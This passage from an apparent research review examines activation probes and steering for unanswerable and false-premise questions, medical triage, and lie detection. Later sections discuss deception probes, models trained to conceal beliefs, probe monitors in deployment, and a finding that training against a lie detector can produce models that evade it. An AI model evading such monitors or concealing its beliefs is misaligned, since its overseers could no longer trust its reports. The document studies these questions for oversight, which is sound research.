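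But adding it also made the models abstain on 95.2% of the answerable questions, only 1.6 percentage points less often than on the unanswerable ones, so it did not make them better at distinguishing the two. The selection method favours this effect because ψ rises whenever abstention becomes more likely, whether or not the question has an answer.

The same direction was nevertheless a good detector. Classifying questions by their projection on it gave macro-F1 scores of 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma, compared with 86.5 and 87.8 for a trained probe. On datasets not used to find the direction, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 7.4% for the direction and 30.2% for the probe. One direction can therefore both control abstention and detect the condition that should trigger it, which is the combination Galeone and colleagues suggested looking for. However, Lavi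 and colleagues took the activations just before the response, from models they had told to say "unanswerable" where appropriate, so the direction may have detected the verdict the model was about to give. They didn't test this by repeating the comparison among questions that drew the same response.

On CREPE's false-premise questions, the directions had F1 scores of 36 to 46 with the original thresholds and 59 to 62 with thresholds reset for CREPE. On SelfAware, the scores after resetting were 71 to 79. If the CREPE scores are macro averages like those from the main experiment, they are better than random guessing but lower than RoBERTa's scores from the text of the questions. This experiment tested only detection, so it doesn't show whether adding the direction would make a model correct a false premise.

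### From false-premise questions to unanswerable videos

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) has a more direct link to false premises. It tests models that answer questions about videos, using 1,404 pairs of items made with a physics simulator. Each pair has an answerable and an unanswerable version. In some pairs, the unanswerable video hides the outcome behind a wall or stops before a chaotic process has finished, such as while a die is still tumbling. In the rest, both versions use the same complete video and only the question changes. Some of the altered questions ask for details that nobody could observe in the video, and others contain false premises, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

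The researchers ran several steering experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B. From each set, they computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 20 and scaled it to length one. They added ten times this vector to the activations for answerable items to test whether the model would start to abstain. For unanswerable items, they subtracted the same amount to test whether it would start to answer. They prompted the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The table shows the share of abstentions before and after steering, with 50 pairs per row.

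| Source of the direction | Videos tested | Answerable, direction added | Unanswerable, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-premise questions | Cut short | 18% → 96% | 76% → 18% |
| False-premise questions | Outcome hidden | 0% → 4% | 46% → 28% |
| Questions about unobservable details | Cut short | 18% → 100% | 76% → 4% |
| Questions about unobservable details | Outcome hidden | 0% → 48% | 46% → 14% |
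| Videos with outcome hidden | Cut short | 18% → 90% | 76% → 0% |
| Videos cut short | Outcome hidden | 0% → 2% | 46% → 40% |

The direction from false-premise questions had a large effect on the unanswerable videos, which stop early. Differences between videos can't explain this effect, because the two items in each false-premise pair share a video. The wording of the false-premise questions probably doesn't explain it either, because the unanswerable videos come with ordinary questions. The direction may therefore represent something more general, such as having no basis for an answer.

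It is unclear how general the effect is, because the same direction had almost no effect on answerable questions when a wall could hide the outcome. Pramono and colleagues argue that directions from hidden outcomes encode a general signal that evidence is missing, whereas those from chaotic videos are specific to that setting. The test videos also matter. The large increases in abstention, to between 90 and 100%, were all on the chaotic set, where the model already abstained on 18% of answerable items. Before the intervention, it never abstained on answerable items in the other set, so it may have been further from abstaining there. This can't be the whole explanation, because two directions of equal length raised abstention on the other set to 48% and 2%.

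Pramono and colleagues compared steered responses with unsteered ones and didn't test random vectors. The vectors' equal lengths also partly compensate for this, because one vector produced only 2% abstention, which shows that steering with a vector of that length doesn't always make the model abstain. The researchers acknowledge that their directions might still represent a general style of hedging.

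Pramono and colleagues pushed answerable items towards abstention and unanswerable ones towards an answer, as Du and Hu did with impossible prompts. Every successful change therefore made the response worse, so the design can't show that the model got better at telling the two kinds of item apart. Choosing the sign that helps each item would require knowing in advance which items were unanswerable.

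The experiments also show how a null result can mislead. When the prompt didn't include the instruction to say "I don't know", adding the directions to Qwen3-VL-8B raised abstention on answerable items only from 0% to 1%. With the instruction, the same directions raised abstention from 11% to 54%, averaged over eight combinations of source and test set. A researcher who used only the first prompt could have concluded that the model doesn't use the signal. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, steering raised abstention to 50% with either prompt, and Gemma 4 E4B was in between.

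Pramono and colleagues interpret this as a gate that the prompt opens. A simpler possibility is that the instruction makes "I don't know" likely enough that steering can then produce it. Both explanations are compatible with the model using the signal.

They also tested whether the signal is present when the model fails to abstain. They restricted the probes' training and test data to unanswerable items that the model had answered confidently, paired with their answerable versions. A probe trained on false-premise questions separated complete videos from those cut short with an AUROC of 0.813 in Qwen3-VL-8B, the same as without the restriction. This comparison nearly holds behaviour fixed, and it suggests that the signal doesn't depend on the model being about to abstain. But the same kind of probe scored 0.507, at chance, on questions about unobservable details. The researchers reported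 the score from the best of 37 layers for each test, which raises all the scores somewhat.

### Unsolvable maths problems

Changing the prompt can also show whether behaviour can change while the signal does not. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested this with 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lacked a necessary fact or contained a contradiction. A contradictory problem resembles a question with a false premise, although the model can find the conflict from the problem alone.

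The researchers trained two linear probes for each of seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 31 billion parameters, using activations from the model's reasoning and answers. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether a problem was unsolvable. The "verbalisation" probe predicted whether the model's text treated it as unsolvable, as judged by another language model. The knowledge probes had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.87, and the verbalisation probes had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.94. The cosine between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.65 in one of the Qwen models with 30 billion parameters. The directions are distinct but overlap considerably, as one would expect if models often say correctly whether a problem has a solution.

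Warning the models in the prompt that a problem might be unsolvable improved their responses, because they abstained more on unsolvable problems and only slightly more on solvable ones. In Gemma-4-31B, the stronger of two general warnings changed the verbalisation probe's classification but not the knowledge probe's on 55.2% of unsolvable problems, and changed the knowledge probe's but not the verbalisation probe's on 8.4%. Most other models showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Xiros and colleagues conclude that prompts mainly change what a model expresses about solvability.

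The training labels make this result less surprising. A problem is solvable or unsolvable whatever the prompt says, so its knowledge label was the same for every prompt. The researchers trained each probe on all the prompts together, which favoured a knowledge probe whose output didn't vary with the prompt. The verbalisation label changed whenever a warning changed the model's response, which favoured a verbalisation probe whose output changed with it. The experiment shows that some information about solvability can remain readable when behaviour changes, but the model's recognition of the fault might still have changed along directions that the knowledge probe was trained not to use.

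The same applies to the finding that failures to abstain show up mainly in the verbalisation direction. On unsolvable problems, the verbalisation probe was trained to separate cases where the model abstained from cases where it made up a solution. The knowledge probe was given the same label for both, so its training would have pushed it to score them alike, even if recognition were weaker when the model made up a solution.

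Xiros and colleagues also steered along the probe directions. At each token of the response, they used

h′ = h + m · n · w

where w is a probe direction of length one, n is the average length of the activations at that layer, and m sets the strength. They report that this can improve abstention. Any gain on unsolvable problems has to be weighed against abstentions on solvable ones, because adding the same vector at every token could simply lower the threshold for abstaining. Their summary of earlier work includes a contrasting result, in which steering along a solvability direction left models' final answers unchanged. That would be surprising if the direction controlled whether the model attempts a solution, but it could happen if the direction had merely proved good at detection.

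### Missed medical emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a much larger difference between probes and outputs. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 patient descriptions and patient messages, of which physicians had labelled 144 as hazardous and 256 as benign. The model flagged 65 of the hazardous cases, or 45.1%. A linear probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the first figure from the second and call the result a 53-point gap between internal knowledge and output.

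AUROC compares the scores of hazardous and benign cases across all thresholds, while 45.1% is a detection rate at one threshold. If the probe's scores for each group followed bell curves of equal width, the probe would also detect 45.1% of hazards at a threshold strict enough to flag only about 0.1% of benign cases. Subtracting that rate from the AUROC would still give 53 points, even though no knowledge had been lost.

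It is fairer to compare the probe with the model's answers at the same false-alarm rate. The model flagged 15.6% of benign cases. At that rate, under the same bell curves, the probe would catch about 97% of hazards, about 52 points more than the model did. The probe therefore seems to be a far better detector than the model's answers. The 52-point difference is similar to the published gap only by coincidence.

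It still isn't a measure of knowledge the model failed to use. The probe learned from physicians' labels, whereas the model received only a prompt. The source of the cases could also have helped the probe. One physician wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other 200 were real messages, including 188 of the 256 benign cases. A detector that recognised only the source would score

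(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = 0.83

Source alone doesn't account for 0.982, but it could account for much of the distance from 0.5.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the misses in four ways. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes information through thousands of named medical concepts. Changing the concepts associated with a hazard corrected at most 17 of 85 missed cases in the main test and lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, so there was no sign that choosing hazard-related concepts helped.

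The other three methods used Qwen2.5-7B, which had missed 79 hazards. For one, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only some of which are active at once. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and set the 20 strongest to their average level in correctly detected cases. This changed none of the verdicts on hazardous cases, even at twice that level. But about 1,455 features were active on each token, so changing 20 may have been too small an edit to affect the response. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses these features.

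For the remaining methods, the researchers averaged the model's activations on the hazards it had caught and subtracted the average for those it had missed. At layer 22, adding this difference at a strength of 1 corrected six misses and turned six detections into misses. At layer 23, it corrected five and lost five, while a random vector of the same strength corrected seven. At a strength of 10, the layer-23 vector corrected 19 of the 79 misses and lost four of the 65 detections, which would raise the detection rate from 45.1% to 55.6%.

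That is the best result of the four methods, but it may be partly due to chance, since the researchers tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they used to compute it. The vector could also have made the model call everything urgent. Showing that triage improved would require knowing how many benign cases the strong version flagged and what a random vector of the same strength would do.

Basu and colleagues also added a different signal from the one they detected. Their probe separated hazardous cases from benign ones, whereas the vector they added separated caught hazards from missed ones. The vector's cosine with the hazard-detection direction was 0.50, so the two only partly overlap. Adding the vector therefore tests the model's tendency to raise the alarm at least as much as its recognition of a hazard. The results show that these particular edits left at least three quarters of Qwen2.5-7B's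 misses uncorrected. They are less clear evidence of the fundamental limits on steering that Basu and colleagues suggest.

### Steering refusals but not answers

More extensive null results come from Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Liu calls these failures overthinking. From the activations at the end of a wrong response, a probe could tell whether it was a case of overthinking or some other kind of failure with 71.6% accuracy, when always choosing the more common class would give 66.7%. (The paper's abstract calls the 71.6% a balanced accuracy, but the main text gives the balanced figure as 62.3%.)

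Liu tried 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength, including directions taken from the probe and edits to several layers at once. None of the combinations meaningfully improved the model's accuracy on 1,273 questions. Nine combinations in Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 percentage points. The same code successfully steered refusals (p = 0.008), so a programming error is unlikely to explain the failures.

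The signal was weak, and most of it appeared late. At the end of the prompt, a probe's accuracy was 54.4%, with chance at 50%. Much of what the probe detected at the end of a response may therefore have resulted from reasoning that had already gone wrong. Adding or removing such a signal wouldn't necessarily repair the step that caused the error.

Fixed steering is also poorly suited to choosing between answers, because the correct option might be A on one question and D on the next, and a single vector can't supply both. It suits refusal better, since a model can refuse each request in much the same way. Challenging a false premise has elements of both tasks. A vector could make the words "That isn't right" more likely on every prompt, but the model would still have to recall the photoelectric effect to tell the user what Einstein won his Nobel Prize for. Liu's results therefore suggest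 that steering may produce objections more easily than informative corrections.

Liu also used concept erasure, which removes the information that a linear probe could use to detect a property. Erasing the overthinking signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random erasures raised it by an average of 0.3 points. The model evidently uses some of what Liu removed, but this may not be the overthinking signal, because about 88% of the overthinking direction coincides with a more general direction separating correct responses from incorrect ones. Adding this general direction to every response lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. An intervention can therefore have a substantial effect without improving answers, so it would be wrong to conclude from the 29 null results that the signal is unused.

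### What a probe reads and what drives the output

A probe's direction can itself be a mixture of components that affect the response and components that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two in Gemma-2-9B. The model judged whether factual statements were true or false, under an instruction to answer deceptively. A probe from earlier work tracked the truth of the statements, and the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to divide its output into parts:

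w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ)

Here w is the probe's direction, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is the direction the feature writes. A large w · dᵢ means the probe is sensitive to the feature. To find the features that influence the answer, the researchers measured how much a small change in each fᵢ would change the "True" logit minus the "False" logit. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings, although this is about nine times as many as chance would produce.

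They then removed different groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still replied "True" or "False" every time, so the changes weren't a sign of general breakdown. The probe's output, by contrast, shifted far more when they removed the probe-only features than the shared ones.

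Part of the difference between the groups arises because the researchers chose the shared features for their estimated influence on the answer. The difference also shrank when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones, so even the probe-only features had some effect. The experiment is stronger evidence that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features affect the answer than that the model does not use the probe-only features.

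Removing the features a probe is most sensitive to can have little effect on a model's answers, partly because some of those features are rarely active. Removing a feature subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activations, so it changes nothing when fᵢ is zero. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by both the probe's sensitivity and the features' activity, removing 16 of them changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as removing the 16 chosen by sensitivity alone. Similarly, if only part of a recognition direction is relevant, someone steering with it could wrongly conclude that the signal has no effect.

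Yet removing even the features that drive the output didn't make the model more accurate. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Accuracy under the deceptive instruction was 40% beforehand and didn't rise. Removing the features mostly pushed the model towards saying "False", and silencing Pandey's shared heads may similarly have pushed the model towards saying yes.

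### Steering that depends on the prompt

Instructions have so far produced clearer gains in discrimination than fixed vectors have. When Pramono and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a low reasoning setting, abstained on 86% of unanswerable items, up from 30%. Its abstentions on answerable items rose only from 1.5% to 4.9%. The benefit was much smaller in Qwen3-VL-8B, where abstentions rose from 28% to 39% on unanswerable items and from 1.1% to 8.9% on answerable ones. An instruction can affect each item differently because the model processes the two together.

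Steering can do this too if the size of the push depends on the signal. One way is to amplify whatever signal is already there:

h′ = h + k(h · u − m)u

Here u is a recognition direction of length one, m is the midpoint between the average signals for faulty and sound prompts, and k sets the strength. The edit pushes prompts with a signal above the midpoint towards "faulty" and those below it towards "sound". Suppose a false-premise prompt has an objection tendency of 3 and a signal 2 above the midpoint, while a sound prompt has a tendency of 4 and a signal 2 below. If each unit of signal adds one unit to the tendency, the edit changes the tendencies to 5 and 2. The model would then be more inclined to challenge the false-premise prompt than the sound prompt, which no fixed vector could achieve in the linear example.

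Xiros and colleagues describe a related method called KAPPA, which other researchers developed for multiple-choice questions. It uses one probe for the correct answer and another for the answer the model is about to give, then adjusts the activations so that the second probe agrees with the first. According to Xiros and colleagues, this closes the gap between the two.

Amplifying the false-premise signal would also test whether the model can use it to choose which premises to challenge. A researcher could amplify the signal on CREPE's questions, with and without false premises, and compare the results with amplification along random directions. If corrections of false premises rose much more than challenges to true ones, amplification would have made the model better at telling them apart. If both rose equally, it would only have made the model challenge premises more often.

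The possible gain from amplifying the signal depends on how good the signal is. In the linear example, as amplification becomes very strong, the ranking of prompts approaches the ranking by the signal alone. The signal Wagner found on CREPE is too weak to classify individual questions reliably, so a model that relied on it entirely would still challenge some sound premises.

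## What the gap between recognition and output offers to oversight

Someone who oversees a model, such as its developer or a company building a product on it, can use a false-premise signal without steering the model. A probe could flag that a fluent answer is about to rest on a false premise. After a failure, it could also help determine whether the model lacked the relevant fact or had it and didn't use it, since the two problems need different remedies.

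A warning is most useful when nothing else about the answer looks wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that output confidence detected hallucinations at least as well as probes did in every model it tested above 410 million parameters. It concludes that probes are worth adding mainly when a system has to act before the model writes anything, for instance by searching for documents. False premises seem to be an exception, because on CREPE, the set of real questions from Reddit, probes detected them moderately well while output confidence was close to useless.

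When the signal is only moderate, using it to screen out questions with false premises can also block most sound questions. Wagner used the probes to decide which CREPE questions a model should answer, aiming to show with 95% confidence that it would answer no more than 15% of those with false premises. Four of the five models met this target on questions set aside for that check. On a separate test set, those four answered only 9 to 25% of the sound questions.

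### Choosing when to challenge a premise

A less drastic option is to let the model answer every question but change its instructions for those the probe flags. Wagner tried this in the pilot where neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Qwen2.5-7B explicitly contested any premise with the standard prompt, which only asks for a short answer. Wagner fixed the hypotheses and design in advance and gave each model 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 without.

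Wagner then added an instruction to briefly point out what was wrong with any false assumption instead of answering. Llama contested 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound ones. The instruction had made the model more likely to object without making it much better at choosing when to object. In one reply, it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

To make the challenges more selective, Wagner gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions the probe scored as most suspect, and used the standard prompt for the rest. The table shows the share of premises each model challenged.

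| Questions that got the instruction | Llama, false premises | Llama, sound premises | Qwen, false premises | Qwen, sound premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% flagged by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

Choosing questions at random reduced both kinds of challenge in proportion. Choosing them with the probe improved the balance, most clearly in Qwen, which did not discriminate when it had the instruction for every question. But with the probe choosing, Llama left 58% of the false premises unchallenged, compared with 26% when it always had the instruction.

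The comparison with random selection shows that the probe's scores are useful, but not that the system needs an internal signal. The pilot did not test other ways to select questions, such as asking the model whether the premise is false, which was a somewhat weaker detector on CREPE, or running a web search.

Llama contested about 67 of the 84 flagged questions, or 80%, compared with 74% of false-premise questions overall. Qwen contested about 81% of its flagged questions, also more than its rate for either kind of question. The probe may therefore be more likely to flag questions that the model is already inclined to contest, which would happen if the probe partly tracked an inclination to object. With so few questions, chance could also explain the difference.

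A challenge helps the user only if the correction is right. Wagner compared the replies with the corrections recorded in CREPE, using a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text supports another. When every question came with the instruction, Llama validly corrected 47% of the false premises and Qwen 61%. Of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises, 53% passed the check. Some of the others replaced the user's mistake with a new one, stated just as confidently. The check missed some valid corrections, so the true rates are probably higher. If 53% of the challenges were also right when the probe's output determined which questions got the instruction, Llama would explicitly and correctly challenge only about 22% of false premises.

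### How many challenges are warranted

Half of the pilot's questions had false premises, probably a far higher share than a deployed model receives. About a quarter of CREPE's questions have them. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false premises in about 13%. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from 7 to 21%.

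This share largely determines whether a challenge is likely to be right. If π is the share of questions with false premises, t the rate at which the model contests them, and f the rate at which it contests sound ones, then the share of challenges that are warranted, known as precision, is

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to Llama's rates, assuming that t and f stay the same as π changes.

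| Share of questions with false premises | Warranted challenges, instruction always given | Warranted challenges, probe choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the pilot) | 56% | 75% |
| 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 13% | 16% | 31% |
| 5% | 6% | 14% |

If one question in twenty has a false premise, then out of 1,000 questions the probe-guided model would contest 21 false premises and 133 sound ones. That is much better than the 37 false and about 540 sound premises it would contest if it always had the instruction. But six out of seven challenges would still be mistaken, and users might soon learn to ignore them.

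With the probe, the precision of the challenges rises by about a third on the balanced sample, so these rates do not support Wagner's claim that it roughly triples. The ratio of warranted to unwarranted challenges rises from 74/57, or 1.3, to 42/14, or 3.0, a factor of 2.3. Changing the share of false premises multiplies both ratios by the same amount, so this factor does not change. Precision always rises by a smaller factor than the ratio does, so it could not triple at any share of false premises.

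### The cost of weak premise checking

Other ways of making models check premises have the same problem. Wang and colleagues compared direct answering with methods that prompt or train a model to look for false premises, using four sets of questions. Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the models tested, scored each response from 1 to 5. On false-premise questions, 5 meant a clear and well-explained correction. On sound questions, it meant answering without challenging anything. They then weighted the two scores by the WildChat estimate:

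overall = 0.13 × (score on false premises) + 0.87 × (score on sound premises)

Methods that did better on false premises generally did worse on sound ones, and direct answering had the best overall score. The table shows averages calculated from the published results for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth, a set of questions about cancer, when the model received no supporting documents.

| Method | False premises | Sound premises | Overall |
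|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Prompt optimised on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
| Prompt optimised on false premises only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
| Decide whether the premise is false, then respond | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

The last two methods correct nearly every false premise, but they would make the model much worse for most users. The prompt optimised on both kinds of question is more encouraging, with an overall score of 4.65 averaged over all four ways of supplying evidence, the same as for direct answering. At least in this model, better premise checking doesn't have to make question answering worse.

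The scoring also favours direct answers, because a response to a sound question gets full marks if it challenges nothing, even if the answer is wrong. A point lost on a sound question counts the same as a point lost on a false premise, but for a patient whose question assumes that a useless treatment works, an uncorrected premise could be much more harmful than an unnecessary challenge.

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the damage to fact-checking. When they asked models to judge individual presuppositions, the models tended strongly to reject whatever they couldn't confirm. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 33% of the true ones, and only 22% when it reasoned first. On Syn-QA², a set of questions built from a database of facts, it accepted 74% of the true presuppositions, or 76% with web search. Even these rates may be too low,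 because a question often has several presuppositions. If a question has three true ones and the model accepts each independently with probability 0.74, it accepts all three only 41% of the time (0.74³).

Training can go wrong in a similar way. After fine-tuning for Cancer-Myth, Qwen2.5-7B challenged all the sound cancer questions. In its training data, every cancer question had a false premise and the sound questions came from a general science set, so the model had probably learned to object to questions about cancer. The team also tried silencing the false premise heads that Yuan and colleagues had reported. In four open models, 91 to 97% of the responses to Cancer-Myth's false premises then received the lowest score, compared with 90 to 95% for direct answering. This is weak evidence against the original finding because the heads were found in other models, and a head that matters in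 one model may have no counterpart in the same position in another.

### Warnings that don't predict wrong answers

A probe can detect a fault accurately and still not predict whether the answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave four small models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some problems, they replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. They also ran one of the models in a reasoning mode. Linear probes separated the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. Among the corrupted problems, they then tested whether the probe's score was higher when the wrong number had caused the model to miss a final answer it otherwise got right. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

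The two results are compatible. If every corrupted problem scores close to the maximum, the scores identify the corruption almost perfectly but can't rank the corrupted problems by how much it matters. The detection result may depend largely on which numbers appear in the text, since a probe on the average of the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, had an AUROC of about 0.91. The failure-prediction result rests on few cases. The models that answered without extended reasoning each solved only 23 to 31% of the 86 clean problems, so the wrong number can have turned at most about 27 correct answers per model into errors.

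Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger repairs. When they had the model redo the suspect step, the share of corrupted problems that the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%. But the repair made nearly as many correct answers wrong as it corrected. Another method sampled several continuations and kept the one with the lowest error score from the probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four answers and made none wrong, which is promising, but four is a very small number.

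A warning about a false premise can be right even when the model's answer is also right. A user might ask, "Where was Einstein living when he won the Nobel Prize for relativity?" The premise is false, but "Berlin" is still the right city. Whether the system should interrupt depends on whether it is meant to prevent wrong answers or to make sure mistaken beliefs are corrected. A probe for false premises is better suited to the second purpose.

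### Ignorance and unused information

If a model goes along with a false premise because it lacks the contradicting fact, giving it documents or search results may help. If its activations already contain information about the error, new instructions or further training might be enough. A probe can help distinguish the two cases, but a high score may come from the wording of the question, and a low score may mean only that the probe missed the signal.

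Asking the model about the premise in a separate conversation adds useful evidence. Suppose a model has given a year when asked when Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. If it also says, when asked directly, that he won the prize for relativity, it most likely lacks the correct fact, even if the probe's score was high. If it denies this and the score was high, information about the error was probably present when it gave the year. If it denies this but the score was low, the model has the fact and may have failed to recall it when answering the original question, as the interference account predicts.

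These inferences are more reliable for large groups of questions than for single ones, because one score is weak evidence either way. Averaging scores over hundreds of failures could show whether the signal is usually present when a model goes along with a false premise, and so which remedy to try first.

### Why unused information is not deception

A model that has information about an error but doesn't mention it isn't necessarily deceiving the user. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and note that ordinary usage also requires an intention to deceive. A false-premise signal establishes neither the belief nor the intention. An accommodating answer may also contain no false statement. For example, "In 1921" gives the right year for the prize Einstein did win.

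Cooney and colleagues also require the model to know that it is lying at the time, so a correct answer in another conversation isn't enough. Even models that researchers trained to say false things may not be lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green could have come to believe it or learned the response as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for often confusing a lack of knowledge with active deception.

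Probes for deception need a different kind of training data from probes for false premises. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the well-known set in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) on contrasting pairs of prompts that told the model either to be honest or to deceive. A false-premise probe learns from differences between questions, so its output is evidence about the question and not about the model's motives. Even the name "deception probe" can mislead, because, as *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out, developers often train these probes on data that teaches them to detect lies instead.

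Apollo reported that its probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold for flagging a response using scores for individual tokens instead of an average for each response. With the threshold corrected, the probes caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

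They then trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. To check that the models held these beliefs, they kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the belief. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest responses. An Apollo-style probe had a median of 0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie, but only 0.52 on the trained versions, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was a threshold that no longer suited the scores. The probe also did poorly when a prompt told the original models to hide a belief about the user's gender, which suggests that it didn't generalise to this kind of lie even without the extra training.

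Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other auditing tools. A false-premise monitor only has to flag questions worth checking, and the check can use outside evidence without settling what the model believed.

### Probes as deployed monitors

Companies already use activation probes in this more modest way, though for a different purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed Google's deployment of such probes in Gemini. Like a false-premise probe, these examine the user's prompt and not the truth of the answer. They need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best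 probes were about as accurate as a separate language model that read each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The probes' main weakness was that they became less reliable when the prompts changed. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, although new designs reduced this problem. A false-premise probe could easily have the same weakness. Wagner's CREPE questions were at most 300 characters long, whereas a user's false assumption may be deep inside a long document.

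Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining the two kinds of monitor. The probe classified the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

A similar arrangement for false premises would send flagged questions to a fact-checker. A probe might flag half of the false premises and 20% of the sound ones, roughly what the CREPE signal allows. Judging by its results on Syn-QA², Gemini 3 Flash with web search would reject about 94% of false presuppositions and 24% of true ones. If 13% of questions have false premises, 27% of the probe's flags would be correct, compared with 37% of the fact-checker's rejections. If the system challenged a premise only when the probe flagged it and the fact-checker rejected it, 60% of its challenges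 would be correct, and it would catch 47% of the false premises. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each question has one presupposition and that the probe's errors are independent of the fact-checker's. The gain would be much smaller on Cancer-Myth, where the same fact-checker rejected most true presuppositions.

Whoever runs such a monitor also has to choose how many false alarms to tolerate, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when that number is low. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports by AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If the scores had followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would imply a catch rate of about 71% at 1% false alarms, so estimates based on such curves can be far too optimistic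 about strict thresholds. The probe also read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash during a replay of what Gemini agents had done. A probe can therefore usefully monitor one model's conduct by reading another's activations, but it then provides no direct evidence of what the monitored model represented.

A monitor also has to keep working when the model changes. In Pandey's experiments, training against sycophancy left the error signal almost unchanged, but that training did not use a detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with a lie detector can produce either honest models or deceptive ones that escape detection, depending on the conditions. A developer who wants a false-premise probe to remain an independent check therefore has good reason to keep it out of training and to retest it whenever the model changes.
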